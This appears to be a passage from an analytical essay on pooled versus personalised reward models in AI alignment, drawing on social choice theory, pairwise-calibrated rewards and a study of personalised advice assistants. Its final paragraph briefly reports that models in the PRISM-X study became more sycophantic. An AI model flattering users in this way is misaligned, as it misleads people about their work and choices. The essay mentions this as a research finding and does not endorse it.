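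The disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined support the first premise. For the second, Gârbacea cites a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If such a rule must respect unanimous preferences and order any two options only by how people rank those two, the group ranking always follows one particular person's. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not transfer directly to reward models, because it concerns rankings of separate options, while a reward model gives continuous scores fitted to probabilities. She keeps only the idea that every way of pooling involves a value judgement, which is true, but letting each user's preferences decide is also a value judgement.

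The third premise combines two complaints. One is that the model neglects a minority. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so the trained model becomes direct, which is exactly what the 60% want but not what the 40% want. The other complaint, which Gârbacea calls "preference mediocrity", is that the model makes compromises that suit nobody. One model can't fail in both ways on the same question, but it can come close over several, because few people may side with the majority every time.

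The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because if personalising made nobody better off, a pooled model's failure to match anyone would be no reason to replace it. The premise holds if the developer knows what each person wants and the model's answer affects only that person. In practice, developers have to estimate what each person wants, and Eldagla and colleagues lost about a percentage point of accuracy when they adapted a shared model to five of a person's choices.

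Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline as a particular author would, which is a different skill from giving a reader the answer they prefer. She responds to the objection that pooled models are good enough by arguing that satisfied users have never had a personalised model to compare. Participants in PRISM-X, who could make that comparison, rated the personalised model only slightly above the pooled one.

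### A decision for many people

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats combining annotators' judgements as a collective decision. A speed limit can be good even if it matches no driver's favourite speed, because people judge it by whether it is fair, whether it works, and whether those affected can accept it.

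In one example, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them $ABC$, four $ACB$, nine $BCA$, four $CAB$ and two $CBA$. Three well-known voting rules give three different results.

| Rule | Group ranking | Voters with exactly that ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | $C, B, A$ | 2 |
| Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places | $A, B, C$ | 4 |
| Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle | $B, C, A$ | 9 |

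Each rule produces some voter's own ranking, so asking whether the result describes anybody does not help to choose between the rules. Asking how many people it describes would favour ranked pairs. But only four people put $C$ last, compared with eight for $B$ and eleven for $A$, so a group that mainly wants to avoid a result many people dislike has a good reason to pick $C$. According to Conitzer and colleagues, researchers generally concluded from Arrow's theorem that they should relax one of its conditions and let the order of two options depend partly on the others, not that groups should stop deciding.

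A reward model can also be judged by welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A rule that averages people's rewards scores the two answers equally, but a rule that multiplies them ranks the first higher, because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$ for each pair of people. Neither rule depends on whether the result resembles anyone's preferences.

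This is enough to show that a model that describes nobody is not necessarily the wrong target. It does not justify the usual pooled model, which developers adopted as a statistical estimate and which is a rather poor decision rule. With a linear reward, it can even contradict a unanimous preference. It is also sensitive to near-duplicate responses, which language models often produce. Suppose 60% of people prefer $A$ to $B$, and the developer adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of $B$ that everyone ranks just below the original. $B$ now wins 70% of its comparisons on average and $A$ still wins 60%, so the pooled model puts $B$ first although nobody's preference between $A$ and $B$ has changed.

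The social-choice reply is also strongest where people have to share one result. Conitzer and colleagues compare building several AI systems to a group splitting up for dinner when it can't agree on a restaurant. They see drawbacks in this approach, since a government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. But much of an assistant's work doesn't require a shared result, since it can give Ana a short summary of a report and Ben a longer one.

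### When there is a right answer

At a livestock show in 1906, visitors guessed the weight of an ox. According to McManus and colleagues, Francis Galton calculated that the average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. Individual guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and only one person guessed 1,197. McManus and colleagues use the story to warn against saying that "people" judged the weight perfectly. But the average is still the right number to use for estimating the ox's weight, even though it describes almost nobody's guess.

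Averaging works here because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 800 people are each typically wrong by 75 pounds, and their errors are independent and centred on the truth, their average is typically wrong by less than 3 pounds.

Votes on factual questions can also be informative. Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two answers gives the correct dose of a medicine, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. If they split 60 to 40, and either answer was equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are $(0.6/0.4)^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The pooled reward difference is only 0.41 because it measures the reliability of one annotator, so it greatly understates how sure the developer should be about the dose. Coyne accepts majority labels for objective facts on similar grounds, but recommends vote shares for community standards, where the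 aim is to estimate the spread of opinion.

It is unclear how much of a reward model's work this covers. Errors in the answers contributed to only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. Pooling also doesn't cancel errors that annotators share. If most annotators trust a confident tone, recruiting more of them will make the reward model favour confident mistakes more reliably.

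Coyne and Gârbacea disagree about the remaining questions, which are matters of taste. Coyne would mostly let the developer settle an assistant's tone, partly because the developer owns the product. Gârbacea lists tone among the things an assistant should adapt to each user. Ownership may entitle a developer to choose the tone, but it is no reason to choose the same one for everybody, so Gârbacea seems to have the better argument when adapting takes few resources.

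### Limits that bind everyone

An assistant should refuse to help with a crime even if a particular user wants it to. Gârbacea agrees, and proposes "bounded personalisation", in which an assistant would adapt freely in style, length, format and level of expertise. It would need safeguards, such as transparency and user control, to adapt on value-laden or emotionally charged subjects or with vulnerable people. Its accuracy, safety-critical information and refusal to produce content that harms others would stay the same for everyone.

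Gârbacea's guiding principle is that behaviour may vary if it mainly affects the user, but not if it affects other people. This doesn't fully explain her list of what may vary. A false answer about Ana's diet mainly affects Ana, yet Gârbacea rightly keeps accuracy universal. A flattering tone counts as style, though it can mislead Ana about her work as badly as a false statement. Some of the limits must therefore protect people from their own preferences, and that needs a separate defence.

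Somebody also has to set the limits. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a right to contest the outcome, which would involve a collective decision of the kind that Conitzer and colleagues study. Pooled approval would be a bad way to make that decision. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. That vote leaves out the claims of the writers whose work the model copies. Similarly, if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's judgments will reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving some people a veto, or giving more weight to those whom a harm would affect most. Such limits apply equally to pooled and personalised models.

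### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection that also applies to personalised reward models. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences depend on context and change over time. Even a reward model that perfectly fit Ana's choices would therefore be the wrong thing to maximise across her whole life. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They propose that a general assistant should aim to meet a standard for good assistants, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what Ana wants, help her with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and respect her deeper values even when they conflict with a momentary request.

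On this view, many annotators are judging whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions, rather than reporting their own preferences. Someone who dislikes sonnets can still say which of two sonnets keeps to the form. If the labels record judgments like these, it hardly matters whether the reward model matches anyone's taste. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the training signal is fixed when it is collected, while users and the world keep changing.

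The objection is persuasive about what annotators do, but two careful annotators can still apply "helpful" differently, and the developer has to combine their judgements. Individual preferences also still matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must learn what each user prefers, as a separate task from learning how to assist. For example, an assistant can't summarise a report well for Ana without some idea of whether she wants 50 words or 500. Her preferences serve as information about how to help her, so describing them wrongly is a fault.

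### Uses that describe a person

| Use of the reward model | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the answer that Ana will like | Ana's own choices |
| Standing in for Ana when testing a product | Ana's own choices, including how often she wavers |
| Forecasting which answer will win a public vote | The share of people who choose each answer |
| Setting one tone for everybody | A fair or beneficial compromise |
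| Checking the dose of a medicine | The correct dose |
| Deciding which requests to refuse | The agreed limits |

A reward model has to describe a person only when it is used to draw conclusions about a particular user. Problems arise when a developer fits a reward model for one use and then relies on it for another. For example, a company that calls its pooled score "what users want" is treating a fact about votes as a claim about each user, which pooled data can't support.

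Coyne describes a related fault: developers present annotators as experts or representatives of the public but keep control of the result. The annotators then seem responsible for harm they never had the power to prevent. OpenAI's researchers were more candid about InstructGPT, writing in a passage Coyne quotes that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

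### Keeping the split

A developer that has only anonymous votes can still avoid reducing them to one score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit several reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and give each a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The share of the weight that favours $A$ over $B$ is

$$\hat p(x,A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big]$$

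where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the share of annotators who prefer $A$, for every pair. A vote of 60 to 40 could come from one function with a weight of 0.6 that favours $A$ and another with a weight of 0.4 that favours $B$.

A few reward functions can approximate how a population splits, for the same reason that a small poll can. If the developer could draw 25 annotators at random and copy their reward functions, the mean squared gap between the functions' split and the population's would be at most $1/(4 \times 25) = 0.01$, or a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are.

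Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, readjust all the weights and repeat. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve.

That comparison overstates the benefit of using several functions, because it assumes a single function gives the whole vote to one side. On a pair with a 60–40 split, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16, but a Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of 0.41 predicts the split exactly. The advantage of several functions is that each one gives a coherent set of rankings and can train its own language model. The developer can then show a user several answers, let the user pick a model, or draw a model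 at random. Letting users pick seems better, since a random draw will often give them the answer they like less.

Pairwise calibration isn't meant to identify who holds which view, and it can't. Suppose everyone cares more about detail than about chattiness, and every pair of answers gets an even vote. Half the people might want detailed, chatty answers while the other half want brief, plain ones, or half might want detailed, plain answers while the other half want brief, chatty ones. Both populations produce the same votes, so a calibrated set of reward functions could match either. If everybody wavers instead, the set will contain two firm views that nobody holds. The method preserves the division of opinion, but its reward functions may not describe real people any better than a pooled model does.

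Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme functions without losing much calibration. They count a function as an outlier if it disagrees with the population much more often than the best single function does. Removing outliers could keep out views that most people would reject, but it could also exclude a legitimate minority, the people Gârbacea most wants to serve. If 10% of people disagreed with the other 90% on every pair, a function that matched the minority would disagree with the population 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the best single function.

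### Five days with a personalised assistant

Gârbacea's fifth premise, that the risks are manageable, needs evidence from people who use personalised systems repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a survey, and a control group's had no information about them. Each of the 4,960 conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

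People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the model. Closeness rose over the five days in every group, with averages of 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. The personalised groups were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, and they felt no more regret about sharing information.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a model that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the memory group's result, because its model had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also note that both groups' models had extra instructions on how to personalise, which seems a likelier cause.

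Memory may have had a subtler downside. The number of personal disclosures rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The memory group also accepted more of the model's plausible suggestions. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that were not corrected for multiple tests, so they justify further study but do not establish harm.

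In the planned comparisons, one difference between a personalised group and the control group remained significant after correction, and it favoured personalisation. After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those with survey profiles had no such drop, and were more comfortable than the control group with asking experts. Every participant talked to an AI, so the study can't show that the conversations caused the drop.

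These results are decent evidence against large, immediate harm from an assistant that knows its user. They are weaker evidence about smaller effects, because the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. Five days is also too short to observe most of the changes that Gârbacea fears, such as people becoming locked into their current values. The study personalised the models through prompts, without training them on users' preferences. Training may carry different risks, but in PRISM-X the pooled model became more sycophantic along with the personalised one, so returning to pooled preferences would not remove the risk of sycophancy.
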